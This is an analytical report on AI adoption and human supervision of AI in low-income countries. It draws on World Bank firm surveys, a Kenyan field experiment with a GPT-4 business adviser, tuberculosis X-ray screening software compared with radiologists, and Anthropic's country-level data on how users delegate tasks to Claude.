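The World Bank finds that new technologies reach poor countries much sooner than the steam engine did, but many firms that have them make little use of them. It now finds the same pattern for AI. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income countries, a 36-fold difference. The share of jobs in which people could use AI was only about three times higher in high-income countries, so the kind of work people do explains only part of the difference. These figures are more than a year old, and they count internet addresses, not people, which probably overstates use in rich countries.

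The closest thing to a measure of autonomy comes from the World Bank's 2026 survey of firms in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. The Bank asked formal firms with at least five workers whether they used AI chatbots, and also whether they used AI agents that perform tasks independently or used AI to automate a process.

| | United States, 5–19 workers | Six developing countries, 5–19 workers | United States, 20 or more workers | Six developing countries, 20 or more workers |
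|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 24% | 17% | 51% | 27% |
| AI agents or process automation | 14% | 8% | 42% | 14% |

Among firms of all sizes, 24% in the United States used agents or process automation, compared with 10% in the six countries. The difference is proportionally larger than for chatbots, as it should be if the rival prediction is right. Basic digital tools explain little of the difference, since small firms in the United States were only 3 percentage points ahead in using websites, messaging apps and standard business software, and larger firms were 6 points ahead. On the World Bank's index of how sophisticated a firm's AI use is, the American lead was 13 points for small firms and 48 for larger ones.

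The larger firms are the furthest behind their American counterparts, even though they are usually better managed than small firms in the same country. This may be because complementary skills matter most in large organisations, where an agent has to fit in with many people's work. A small shop that wants a chatbot to write its advertisements needs far fewer of these skills.

Within the six countries, firms with above-median management practices are about 17 percentage points more likely to have adopted some form of AI, after allowing for country and industry. Exporters, more productive firms and firms that had already introduced new products also tend to use more AI and to use it in more sophisticated ways. These are correlations, and ambitious owners may both manage well and like new technology. But the correlations suggest that AI in these countries tends to be in firms that are relatively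 able to supervise it.

Estimates of AI adoption vary so much between surveys that only comparisons within one survey mean much. The World Bank's *How AI travels* describes a June 2025 survey of more than 2,200 companies backed by its investment arm, in which roughly 40% reported some use of AI. These companies had already attracted professional investors, so they are not typical. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, reports 69% for firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, based on a survey of senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026. Comparing the two figures would show little about rich and poor countries, because the surveys covered such different firms.

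The mix of jobs also limits how much work AI could take over. Most people in low- and middle-income countries do manual work, and jobs in finance or software are relatively rare. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in these countries and assist workers in another 16.2%. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2%.

The 4.5% figure may understate how much work poorer countries could hand to AI, because it is a share of existing jobs. A country with one radiologist per million people has almost no radiology jobs to automate, but it may have more unread X-rays than a country with a hundred per million, and the shortage of radiologists makes unsupervised AI tempting.

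### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Some businesses adopt AI and then do worse. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, then measured the effect on revenues and profits over five months.

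The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow but not, it seems, in the questions they asked or the advice they received. According to the World Bank, weaker owners acted on generic advice even when it didn't suit their business.

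The AI in this experiment had very little autonomy. It could only make suggestions, and an entrepreneur had to consider and act on each one before it had any effect, which is a form of human review. The weaker entrepreneurs still lost money. They were like the less educated farmers Nelson and Phelps described, except that those farmers protected themselves by waiting, and few people will wait to try a chatbot because it is so easy to do.

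Scarcity will keep AI out only if people who get bad results from it stop using it. The experiment doesn't show that they do. A shopkeeper whose takings fall by 10% over a few months could easily blame a new competitor or the weather. The experiment also studied entrepreneurs in only one country and used GPT-4, which was much weaker than today's models. Better models may give advice that is harder to misuse, but they still depend on what the owner tells them about the business.

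### Low use does not mean close supervision

Almost all of this evidence is about how much AI people use rather than how they supervise it. In the formula *U* = *N* × (1 − *r*), the theories explain why *N*, the number of decisions a region hands to AI, would be low, but they include almost nothing about *r*, the share that a person reviews.

The survey figures suggest how far a low *N* could protect poorer regions. Out of every 100 firms, 24 in the United States and 10 in the six developing countries use AI agents or process automation. If each of these firms hands over the same number of decisions and the American firms leave 20% of them unreviewed, the firms in the developing countries would have to leave 48% unreviewed to match the American total per 100 firms. If the American firms leave more than about 42% unreviewed, the others could not match that total even if they reviewed nothing.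 On these assumptions, the United States could easily have more unsupervised AI for now. But a customer of one of the 10 firms might be much less likely than an American customer to have a person check her case.

AI may also depend less on skilled users than diesel engines and office computers did, because it can supply the missing skill. In the tuberculosis example, both clinics began with the same success rate at reading X-rays. Suppose instead that the better-run clinic has a radiologist who succeeds 85% of the time, while the other relies on a nurse who succeeds 20% of the time. Software that succeeds 90% of the time brings 41 extra cures in the better-run clinic and 168 in the other. At a price worth 100 cures, only the worse-run clinic should now buy it, and that clinic has nobody who can check the software. Kremer's model can therefore predict that AI will go where skills are plentiful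 or where they are scarce, depending on whether it needs skilled workers or replaces missing ones.

Some signs suggest that people can start using AI with very few complementary skills. According to the World Bank, 21% of Nigerian firms that mainly keep handwritten records use AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. Small models are also becoming more capable. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024 the smallest such model had 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone. A country that keeps its AI simple because it lacks engineers and reliable internet could therefore still end up with quite capable AI.

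The Kenyan results suggest that this reply has limits. The adviser offered weaker entrepreneurs the business knowledge they lacked, but not the judgement to use it. AI can probably replace a missing skill more easily in a narrow task, such as reading an X-ray, than in an open-ended one, such as running a shop.

Some firms may get AI without deciding to adopt it. The World Bank expects AI to improve the messaging apps and business software that small firms already use, and more than three-quarters of firms in its six developing countries use such tools. If a supplier adds an agent to an accounting package, the owner may start relying on it before anyone has asked whether it works. The caution that Nelson and Phelps saw in less educated farmers would not protect that owner, because it helps only when people have to choose the new technology.

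### Findings that would separate the two views

If scarcity leads to unsupervised AI, a clinic that loses its radiologist will let its screening software decide alone, but if AI needs skilled people to be worth using, the clinic will switch the software off or give it simpler work. Comparing many clinics before and after they lose a radiologist would test these views better than comparing countries, which differ in too many other ways.

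Two results cited by the World Bank fit the view that a lack of skill and information keeps AI out. In Czechia, a programme that combined training, learning from other firms and trying out different AI tools raised AI adoption by 26%. A study of start-ups in several countries found that telling them how others had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44%. But the adoption figures don't show whether people in those firms checked more or less of the AI's work.

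A better study would follow the same AI tool in many firms and record how many decisions it made and how many of them a person reviewed before they took effect. If firms with fewer experts used the tool less but reviewed the same share of its decisions, scarcity would be keeping AI out without weakening supervision. If they also reviewed a smaller share, both views would be partly right, and poorer regions would use less AI but supervise it less closely.

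Adoption rates will provide another test as agents become easier to set up. If badly managed firms still don't use agents when starting takes almost no skill, complementary skills must matter for more than getting started. But if these firms catch up with American ones in using agents while the number of people able to check the agents hardly grows, today's low adoption will have only delayed unsupervised AI.

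## The case that unsupervised AI can be better than no expert

Neither of these predictions settles whether unsupervised AI does more harm than good. In a district with no radiologist, it should often be compared with having neither an AI nor an expert. Without either, a patient may go home with undiagnosed tuberculosis and infect her family. People who take the third position therefore deny that less supervision always means more risk.

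Tuberculosis screening is probably the best test of this position, because researchers have compared software with expert readers on the same patients and checked both against laboratory tests. The disease is curable but still kills more than a million people a year, partly because many who have it never get a diagnosis.

### From X-ray to diagnosis

Computer-aided detection software uses a neural network to give each chest X-ray an abnormality score, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. A higher score means tuberculosis is more likely, but the score is not a probability. The screening programme picks a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it give a sputum sample for a confirmatory test, while the rest go home without one.

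Lowering the threshold raises the software's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, but reduces its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The right threshold therefore depends on how many confirmatory tests the programme can afford.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a programme in Manila chose its threshold. It started at 25 because that matched its radiologists' referral rate of 35%. Referrals soon rose to 37.5%, so staff raised the threshold to 28 and eventually to 32. Fewer than 25% of people then needed a sputum test, while the share of screened people with a positive test fell only from 4.9% to 4.2%.

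A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large trial in South Africa and Lesotho had to reset its thresholds because the scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment. The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, lists four ways to choose a threshold, from "set and forget" to a full local study. The more careful ones need skilled staff and data, and only the manufacturer can change the setting in the software. A programme without such staff may therefore have nobody to supervise the threshold or the reading of each X-ray, and a bad threshold affects every patient.

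The usual confirmatory test, Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra (Xpert), detects the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. It catches many of the software's false alarms before anyone starts treatment. But the software has the most autonomy when it sends people home, because they never take the test and Xpert can't catch the cases the software missed.

### What the World Health Organization allows

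In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes may use such software "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays. The recommendation covers screening, where a programme looks for the disease in a whole population, and triage, where a clinic decides which patients need further tests. WHO made the recommendation conditional, so programmes do not have to follow it, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

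WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes its expert panel's review of three independent evaluations of three X-ray-reading software products. The accuracy of both the software and human readers varied between settings, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. The panel thought the comparison might be unfair to the software, because in many places general practitioners with no radiology training read the X-rays.

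The recommendation applies only to people aged 15 and over, to frontal digital X-rays and to tuberculosis of the lungs. A new product must also perform at least about as well as the three the panel reviewed. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), an announcement republished by the European patient group EATG, reports that six products have since met WHO's standards in an independent evaluation. WHO still does not recommend them for children, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. WHO (2025) kept the original recommendation in a later guideline.

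### Screening 1,000 people

*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from five community studies in South Africa. It compared one product, CAD4TB, with expert readers on 501 people who had tuberculosis and 938 who did not. The table applies the results to 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis, a prevalence of 1% that is close to South Africa's. The last two columns use the study's estimates for Xpert, which imply that it detects 65% of cases and wrongly diagnoses 2% of people without the disease. These columns assume that Xpert works equally well whether an expert or the software flagged the X-ray.

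| Method | Cases flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Cases confirmed by Xpert | Wrong diagnoses after Xpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert flags any abnormality | 8.6 | 497 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Software, threshold 10 | 8.5 | 454 | 5.6 | 9 |
| Expert flags signs of active tuberculosis | 7.1 | 361 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Software, threshold 24 | 7.6 | 291 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Software, threshold 50 (manufacturer's setting) | 6.2 | 102 | 4.0 | 2 |
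| Xpert for everyone, no X-ray | – | – | 6.5 | 20 |

The software did at least as well as the experts. At a threshold of 10, it flagged almost as many cases as an expert who flagged any abnormality, with 43 fewer false alarms. At 24, it flagged slightly more cases than an expert looking for active tuberculosis, with 70 fewer false alarms. The difference between software and no screening is much larger, about five confirmed cases per 1,000 people.

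That overstates the benefit somewhat, because some of these people would later have gone to a clinic with a cough. But many would have had no reason to go. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) reports that the trial screened 20,023 adults in South Africa and Lesotho and confirmed tuberculosis in 100, and that 46% of those 100 had none of the four main symptoms. Of the 78 whom the trial identified at enrolment, 90% were on treatment within eight weeks.

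With a threshold of 10, about nine healthy people are told they have tuberculosis for every five or six who really have it, and those nine may take months of unnecessary medicine. Screening is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding one case outweighs the harm of about 1.6 wrong diagnoses, leaving aside the cost of running the programme. Most people would probably accept that trade, since untreated tuberculosis can kill and spreads. But if the prevalence were 0.1% instead of 1%, there would be more than 16 wrong diagnoses for each correct one. An expert reader would not solve this problem, because her false alarms would go to the same imperfect test.

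A programme without radiologists could also skip the X-rays and give everyone an Xpert test. That finds more cases, but it costs more and leads to about twice as many wrong diagnoses. Scott and colleagues estimate that the cost for 10,000 people, including treatment, is $305,338 if everyone takes the test and $220,036 if only people whose X-rays the software scores above 5 do. With $220,036, a programme that tested everyone could reach about 7,200 people and find 47 cases, while one that used the software would find 59.

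### Accuracy in other places and groups

The software's specificity looks poor in South Africa, where many people have scars from earlier tuberculosis. It may also be understated, because three of the five studies took sputum only from people with symptoms or particular risks. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people in Uganda, with or without symptoms, who were screened with a different product, qXR. At the study's lower threshold, qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 83.6%. With the prevalence in the table, that specificity would produce about 162 false alarms per 1,000 people, compared with 545 for CAD4TB at about the same sensitivity.

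The sensitivity figure from Uganda is less certain than it looks because the researchers did not test the roughly 83% of participants who scored below the lower threshold. If 0.1% of these people had tuberculosis, as Sung and colleagues assumed, the software missed about 44 cases. If 0.3% did, it missed about 132, and its sensitivity was 74.5%. A programme cannot know how many cases its software misses unless it tests some of the people the software clears. Testing a random sample of them would give an estimate without requiring a radiologist, although the sample would need to be large because cases are rare.

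Human readers vary too. In EMJ's *CAD Chest X-Ray for Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, two radiologists and a software product read the X-rays of 498 patients with symptoms. The first radiologist flagged 50 images and the second flagged 99. Among patients with Xpert-confirmed tuberculosis, the first radiologist detected 64.7% of cases, while the second radiologist and the software each detected 76.5%. A patient's chance of being flagged could therefore depend more on which radiologist read the X-ray than on whether software replaced the radiologist.

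In South Africa, the software was less accurate for people with HIV, people over 55 and people who had had tuberculosis before. Scott and colleagues found an area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis scores higher than one without it, of 0.85 for people without HIV and 0.76 for people with it. People with HIV are also more likely to die of tuberculosis, so an average can hide the most dangerous errors. The software did better with people who were probably infectious, flagging all 44 of them at a threshold of 5. This result slightly overstates the software's performance, because one sign used to classify people as infectious was a cavity visible on the X-ray.

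### When screening is worth the money

The World Bank contrasts two assessments of qXR, software that reads X-rays. Clinics in Maharashtra, India, were already taking X-rays and paying radiologists to read them. The software was more accurate and cheaper, so replacing the radiologists was an easy decision. In Nigeria, lung health camps had been screening people by asking about their symptoms. Adding portable X-ray machines and the software found only eight more cases, at a much higher cost. Because the camps already had a cheap service, it wasn't enough for the software to be better than nothing.

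Screening in the South Africa and Lesotho trial cost an average of $20 per person and $5,454 per case found. Harkare and colleagues put the cost of one software reading at $0.80, while each Xpert test cost $10.51. The largest expense was staff in South Africa and vehicles in Lesotho. A radiologist who charged several times as much as the software would still add little to the $20 per person. The main reason to screen without radiologists is that there are too few of them.

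A health ministry may be able to save more lives by spending $5,454 on something other than finding one case of tuberculosis. The cost per case would fall to $2,887 if 1% of the people screened had the disease, so whether the software is worth buying could depend on how common tuberculosis is in each district.

### Eye screening in India and Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness without timely treatment. A nurse can photograph the retina, but grading the picture normally takes a trained specialist. Software can grade it within minutes, so the patient may learn the result before leaving the clinic.

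The Indian state of Tamil Nadu has introduced large-scale AI screening for the disease. This shows that a state can organise such a service, but not how many people have kept their sight because of it. The eye software described earlier rejected many of the pictures nurses took in Thai clinics because of the lighting. Tests on a research collection of clear pictures would not have revealed this problem. For every 1,000 pictures, staff would have to retake more than 200 or send the patients to a specialist, whose time the software was meant to save.

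Other tools have had similar problems outside the laboratory. The World Bank cites a study in Rwanda that tested whether language models could use recordings of consultations to decide which patients to refer. Nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. Even an accurate model can't help a patient whose recording is inaudible, and she may be worse off if staff have stopped making the decision themselves.

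Still, some results from clinics support the third position. In Bangladesh, AI eye screening raised the number of patients screened per day by 39.5%. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up on a referral when AI graded their pictures than when a person graded them later. The Rwandan patients had access to an expert, but a slow one, so unsupervised AI may do better than an expert whose answer arrives after the patient has gone home.

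A referral helps only if somebody can treat the patient. The Xpert test can confirm tuberculosis without a specialist, and nurses can often give out the drugs, but a patient with a damaged retina usually needs an eye doctor. If a district has few eye doctors, faster screening will mostly lengthen their waiting lists. The World Bank warns about such bottlenecks in public health systems.

### A lower standard for poorer patients

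Critics can object that a patient in Lusaka deserves the same care as one in London, and that "better than nothing" could excuse almost any product. If the alternative is no diagnosis, software that detects one case in ten looks like progress. Governments also partly decide what the alternative is, so a ministry that refuses to train radiologists cannot fairly cite their absence as proof that patients have no better option.

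Whether tuberculosis software gives patients a lower standard of care depends on what they are entitled to. If they are entitled to equally accurate readings, the software seems to meet the standard, at least on average, because it matches expert readers. But it cannot meet a standard that requires a person to consider their case, however accurate it becomes. Accuracy seems more important for a routine X-ray, since a patient with tuberculosis gains little from a person who misses it. Still, a person can also notice that the patient is frightened or has a broken rib. The products WHO reviewed in 2020 could not detect other lung diseases, although newer ones typically can, according to the World Bank.

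WHO's evidence summary distinguishes people who seek care from people who don't. Someone who feels well and is screened at a market would otherwise have gone untested. If the software misses her tuberculosis, she is in about the same position as without screening, unless the clear result leads her to ignore a later cough. A patient who comes to a clinic with a cough might have got a sputum test from the nurse, so she is worse off if the software misses her tuberculosis and the nurse sends her home.

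Missed cases are also more common in clinics, because more of the patients are ill. WHO puts the prevalence of tuberculosis below 5% in screening but at 10% to 20% in triage. If software detects 90% of cases in both settings, it misses one case per 1,000 people when the prevalence is 1%, but 15 per 1,000 when it is 15%. The argument that software is better than no service is therefore much stronger for screening than for triage, even though WHO's recommendation covers both.

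### Consent without knowledge

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), Brown and Yamoah argue that patients in sub-Saharan Africa often don't know when software is making decisions about them. They discuss tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and health chatbots in Ghana. In each case, they find no established way for patients to learn that an AI was involved, ask for a person to check its answer, or get an explanation. A patient who doesn't know that software cleared her is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

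Their evidence comes mainly from published studies and policy documents, not from interviews with patients. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems. Some programmes may explain the software without writing about it. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that community members in Manila had mixed views about how reliable such "high-tech" tools were, so at least some of them knew enough to have doubts.

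Disclosure is an easy remedy. Brown and Yamoah suggest that a health worker could tell the patient in the patient's own language, or that a phone app could display a notice. Participants in the trial in South Africa and Lesotho gave written consent, or witnessed oral consent if they could not read. Staff in routine programmes have less time, but a shortage of radiologists does not justify omitting disclosure, because a nurse who can explain how to stand for an X-ray can also say that a computer will read it.

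Consent does not solve the whole problem, though. A patient whose only alternative is no diagnosis will probably accept the software whatever its quality, so her agreement does not show that the programme has chosen a good product or a sensible threshold.

### Temporary substitutes that become permanent

The World Bank warns that software could make radiology a less attractive career, besides taking away the routine work that trainees learn from. That would leave fewer people to treat patients and monitor the AI. Suppliers may offer free pilots or sell below cost to win customers, and switching becomes more expensive as a clinic's data and routines come to depend on one product. A ministry could then face a higher bill and have no radiologists to fall back on.

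This objection is weaker for tuberculosis screening than for radiology in general. Few of the people these programmes screen would otherwise have had a radiologist read their X-ray, so the software takes little work from the profession. It may even create work for radiologists by finding other abnormalities that need a specialist. Radiologists may not be the long-term solution either. WHO (2026) has recommended tests that staff can run near the patient, as well as tongue swabs for collecting samples. If these become cheap enough, many programmes may stop using X-rays to choose whom to test.

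A ministry can reduce the risk of dependence by keeping the rights to its data and budgeting for training as well as software. The objection is strongest when the ministry does neither and treats every X-ray read by software as evidence that it needs fewer doctors.

### Should every diagnosis be open to review?

Brown and Yamoah hold that no autonomous diagnostic system should produce a clinical outcome that is "final and unreviewable". A patient or clinician must be able to ask a human professional to review the output before anyone acts on it. A system that doesn't allow this fails their standard "regardless of the system's technical performance".

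Defenders of unsupervised AI can reply that in some places this rule would mean no diagnosis at all. If a screening team cannot reach a qualified reader, it must switch the software off, and about five people per 1,000 lose a correct diagnosis. Brown and Yamoah do not answer this directly. They present their principles as hypotheses and leave future research to determine whether clinics with few resources could provide such reviews.

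But the rule requires a radiologist to review an X-ray only when somebody asks. In the earlier example of one radiologist per million people, each radiologist would have to read about 200 images every working day to review them all. If 2% of patients asked for a review, she would read about four. Many countries could manage that by sending images to a distant hospital, although requests might rise once patients knew they could make them.

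For tuberculosis, a sputum test is a better second opinion than another reading of the X-ray. A radiologist who disagrees with the software can only send the patient for that test. A nurse could order it herself, for about $10.51, for anyone who has a cough or doubts the software's all-clear. This lets a person overrule the software without a radiologist, so it may satisfy the purpose of the rule even where nobody can meet its strictest interpretation.

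The case for unsupervised software is sound when a programme screens people who would otherwise get no test, has measured the software's accuracy locally, confirms positive results and can treat the people it diagnoses. Insisting on a radiologist would then leave sick people undiagnosed and might not improve accuracy. The programme should still tell patients about the software and test a sample of the people the software clears.

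Brown and Yamoah's argument is stronger when a patient has come for help and a clear result could deny her care that staff would otherwise have given. It is also stronger when a qualified person can be reached by phone or internet, or when the treatment is dangerous and no separate test confirms the diagnosis. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, for example, no test like Xpert follows to catch the mistake. In such cases, the lack of a doctor on site is a reason to find one by phone instead of relying on the chatbot alone.

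Few uses of medical AI have been studied as thoroughly as tuberculosis screening. The World Bank cites a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 57 of them tested frontline care tools with real patients and providers in places with few resources. Only 17 of those measured the effects on health, the quality or quantity of care, or its cost. For most other tools, the claim that unsupervised AI is better than no expert is still a guess.

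## What usage data show about delegation across countries

AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do show how people divide a task between themselves and the AI, which surveys of firms mostly miss. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares countries using conversations with Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Users in countries where few people use Claude more often hand it a whole task, while users in countries where many people do more often work through the task with it. Many of the low-use countries are poor, so the finding seems to support the view that scarcity leads to unsupervised AI.

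### Sorting a million conversations

Appel and colleagues randomly sampled 1 million conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025 on free and Pro accounts of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They used IP addresses to work out the country. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the conversations and the researchers saw only totals.

Each conversation was classified as one of five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user tells it what to change. The other three patterns count as augmentation: the user and Claude develop a piece of work together, the user asks for an explanation, or the user asks for comments on work they have already done. A country's automation share is the percentage of its conversations in the first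 two patterns. The worldwide share was 49%.

The Anthropic AI Usage Index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Israel scored 7.00, the United States 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20. Use rises with income, and 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more use. But not every country with a low score is poor, since Kuwait is in the same bottom group as Ghana and Rwanda.

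### Comparing like with like

People in different countries use Claude for different tasks. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but only about a third worldwide. If users everywhere tend to delegate coding tasks in full, that alone would give India a high automation share.

To remove this effect, Appel and colleagues first calculated the automation share each country would have if its users automated each kind of task at the worldwide rate. They multiplied each task's share of the country's conversations by that task's worldwide automation rate, then added up the results. They used this expected share to predict both the country's actual automation share and its score on the Usage Index, and calculated how far each actual value was above or below its prediction. They then checked whether countries that use Claude more than their tasks predict also automate less than their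 tasks predict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users worldwide automate 60% of coding conversations and 40% of writing conversations. A country where coding is three-quarters of all use and writing is the rest has an expected automation share of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55%. A country where coding is only one quarter has an expected share of 45%. If the two countries' actual shares are 60% and 44%, the mix of tasks can account for about 10 of the 16 points between them, but not the other 6.

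The procedure gives the same slope as a single regression:

automation share = *a* + *b* × Usage Index + *c* × expected automation share + error.

Appel and colleagues found that *b* was −3.1, so among countries with the same mix of tasks, each extra point on the index goes with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. The index accounts for 39% of the variation between countries that the mix of tasks leaves unexplained (R² = 0.39). This is a fairly strong relationship for a comparison between countries, and chance is very unlikely to have produced it.

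The table applies the slope to some of the published index scores, so its figures are predictions from the fitted line for countries with the same mix of tasks, not the shares Appel and colleagues observed.

| Country | Usage Index, August 2025 | Predicted automation share compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 10.5 points lower |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 3.0 points lower |
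| United States | 3.62 | – |
| Germany | 1.84 | 5.5 points higher |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 10.1 points higher |
| India | 0.27 | 10.4 points higher |
| Nigeria | 0.20 | 10.6 points higher |

A shortage of skilled people doesn't explain this pattern very well. German and American factories have almost the same management scores, yet the line predicts an automation share 5.5 points higher in Germany than in the United States. India's management score is far below Germany's, but its predicted automation share is only 4.9 points higher than Germany's. The line predicts a 16-point difference between Germany and Israel, though both are rich. It predicts almost no difference among poor countries, because their index scores are all close to zero.

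Appel and colleagues used adoption to predict automation in their regression, and they didn't test whether income, management scores or the number of specialists would predict it better. They also left out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. A country with 0.1% of the world's working-age people needed an index score of at least 0.2 to be included, so the analysis probably left out many of the places with the fewest experts.

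The result is about the share of conversations that people automate, not the number. Working-age Americans have about 18 times as many Claude conversations per person as Nigerians. If Americans automated 45% of theirs and Nigerians 55.6%, Americans would still have almost 15 times as many automated conversations per person. These figures are therefore not evidence that poorer regions already have more unsupervised AI in total.

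### Why automation is not autonomy

Anthropic (2026) ran a similar analysis on a million conversations from November 2025. It also had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the decision-making each user had left to the AI. *Economic primitives*, the January report on the results, uses the request "Translate this paragraph into French" to explain why the new rating was needed. Automation is high because the user hands over the whole task, but the AI has little autonomy because the original paragraph determines almost everything about the answer.

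Conversely, a conversation that counts as augmentation can leave the important decisions to Claude. Someone might discuss a new business with Claude for an hour and let it choose the product, the price and the customers.

The two measures can diverge widely, as they do for businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API). In the November data, 64% of API requests were directive, compared with 32% of chat conversations, but API users gave Claude less autonomy on average. Their requests include narrow jobs such as sorting emails under labels the business has already chosen.

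Countries with higher usage had lower automation shares in November, and their users also gave Claude less autonomy. The autonomy result is more relevant to supervision, since a wrong decision usually matters more than a clumsy translation. But the published comparison of autonomy doesn't adjust for differences in tasks. Users in low-use countries brought Claude tasks that would take a person longer to do alone, and longer tasks probably contain more decisions. A Kenyan programmer who asks for a whole application leaves more decisions to Claude than a Canadian who asks for a recipe, even if both would delegate the same amount on the same task.

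Among American states, Anthropic found no significant relationship between usage and either automation or autonomy. Anthropic suggests that states may differ too little in income and in how people use Claude for a relationship to show. There were also fewer states than countries to compare. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a relationship, but it is what one would expect if the differences between countries came from national factors such as school calendars, prices or language.

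The automation share also depends on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues had an older version of Claude classify the August conversations, it counted 45% of them as automated instead of 49%. This gap is more than half the difference in automation share associated with two points on the index. Classification errors cancel out in the comparison if they are the same in every country, but they may not if the model classifies conversations in Portuguese or Swahili less accurately than those in English.

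### Who uses Claude in low-use countries

A country's Claude users are a small and unusual part of its population, and the countries may differ mainly in who these people are. Students are an obvious example. In November, coursework made up 19% of all Claude.ai conversations, and its share was highest in the countries with the lowest income per head. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.64 between a country's income and how common schoolwork was as users' main purpose. Leisure use rose with income about as strongly. (The two sources disagree about paid work, which Anthropic found more common in richer countries and the other study found somewhat more common in poorer ones.)

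A student who pastes in an assignment and asks for the answer produces a directive conversation. Adjusting for tasks may not remove this effect, because the adjustment groups conversations by kind of work, and a student fixing a program can fall into the same category as a professional fixing one. But students also ask for explanations, which count as augmentation, so it isn't clear that more coursework would raise a country's automation share. Either way, a teacher often marks coursework afterwards, and a mistake in it seldom hurts anyone but the student.

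When a sample is taken can also affect the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The original comparison used data from a week in early August, when most European and American schools are closed and many schools elsewhere are open.

Free accounts could have a similar effect. Anthropic notes that countries differ in their ability to pay for Claude and that coursework may suit free accounts better than complex professional work does. Free accounts also limit usage, so someone who expects to reach the limit has a reason to ask for the finished product in one message, which would look like a preference for automation.

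Appel and colleagues guessed instead that the early adopters in each country like to automate, but later data are evidence against this. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users gave fewer directive instructions and more often developed their work with Claude over several steps. If low-use countries had unusually many experienced users, their automation shares should therefore be lower, not higher.

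The longer-standing users were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference fell to 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was 4 points when it also controlled for country, language, model and purpose. People may be learning to get good results with practice. But the comparison leaves out anyone who signed up, got poor results and stopped, and early users may have been more skilled from the start.

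Low-use countries may have many new users who hand over whole tasks because they haven't yet learned when Claude needs guidance. If so, scarcity would still help explain the delegation, but the shortage would be of skill in using Claude, not of radiologists or managers, and it might disappear within months as people gain experience. To test this, Anthropic would need to publish automation shares by country for users who had been on the service equally long.

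The gender mix of users may matter too. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic found that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's in the same broad occupations. If 90% of users were men in one country and 60% in another, this gap alone would make the first country's automation share about 2 points higher. The 7.3-point gap comes from survey respondents, only 12% of whom were women, and it is a guess that the gender mix varies this much between countries.

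Culture is the least tested explanation. People in some countries may find it more natural to instruct an assistant than to discuss a draft with one. Appel and colleagues mention culture but had no measure of it.

### How much work AI could take over

The same June report included a survey in which Anthropic asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude use. Respondents in high-income countries put the share about 10 percentage points lower than other respondents.

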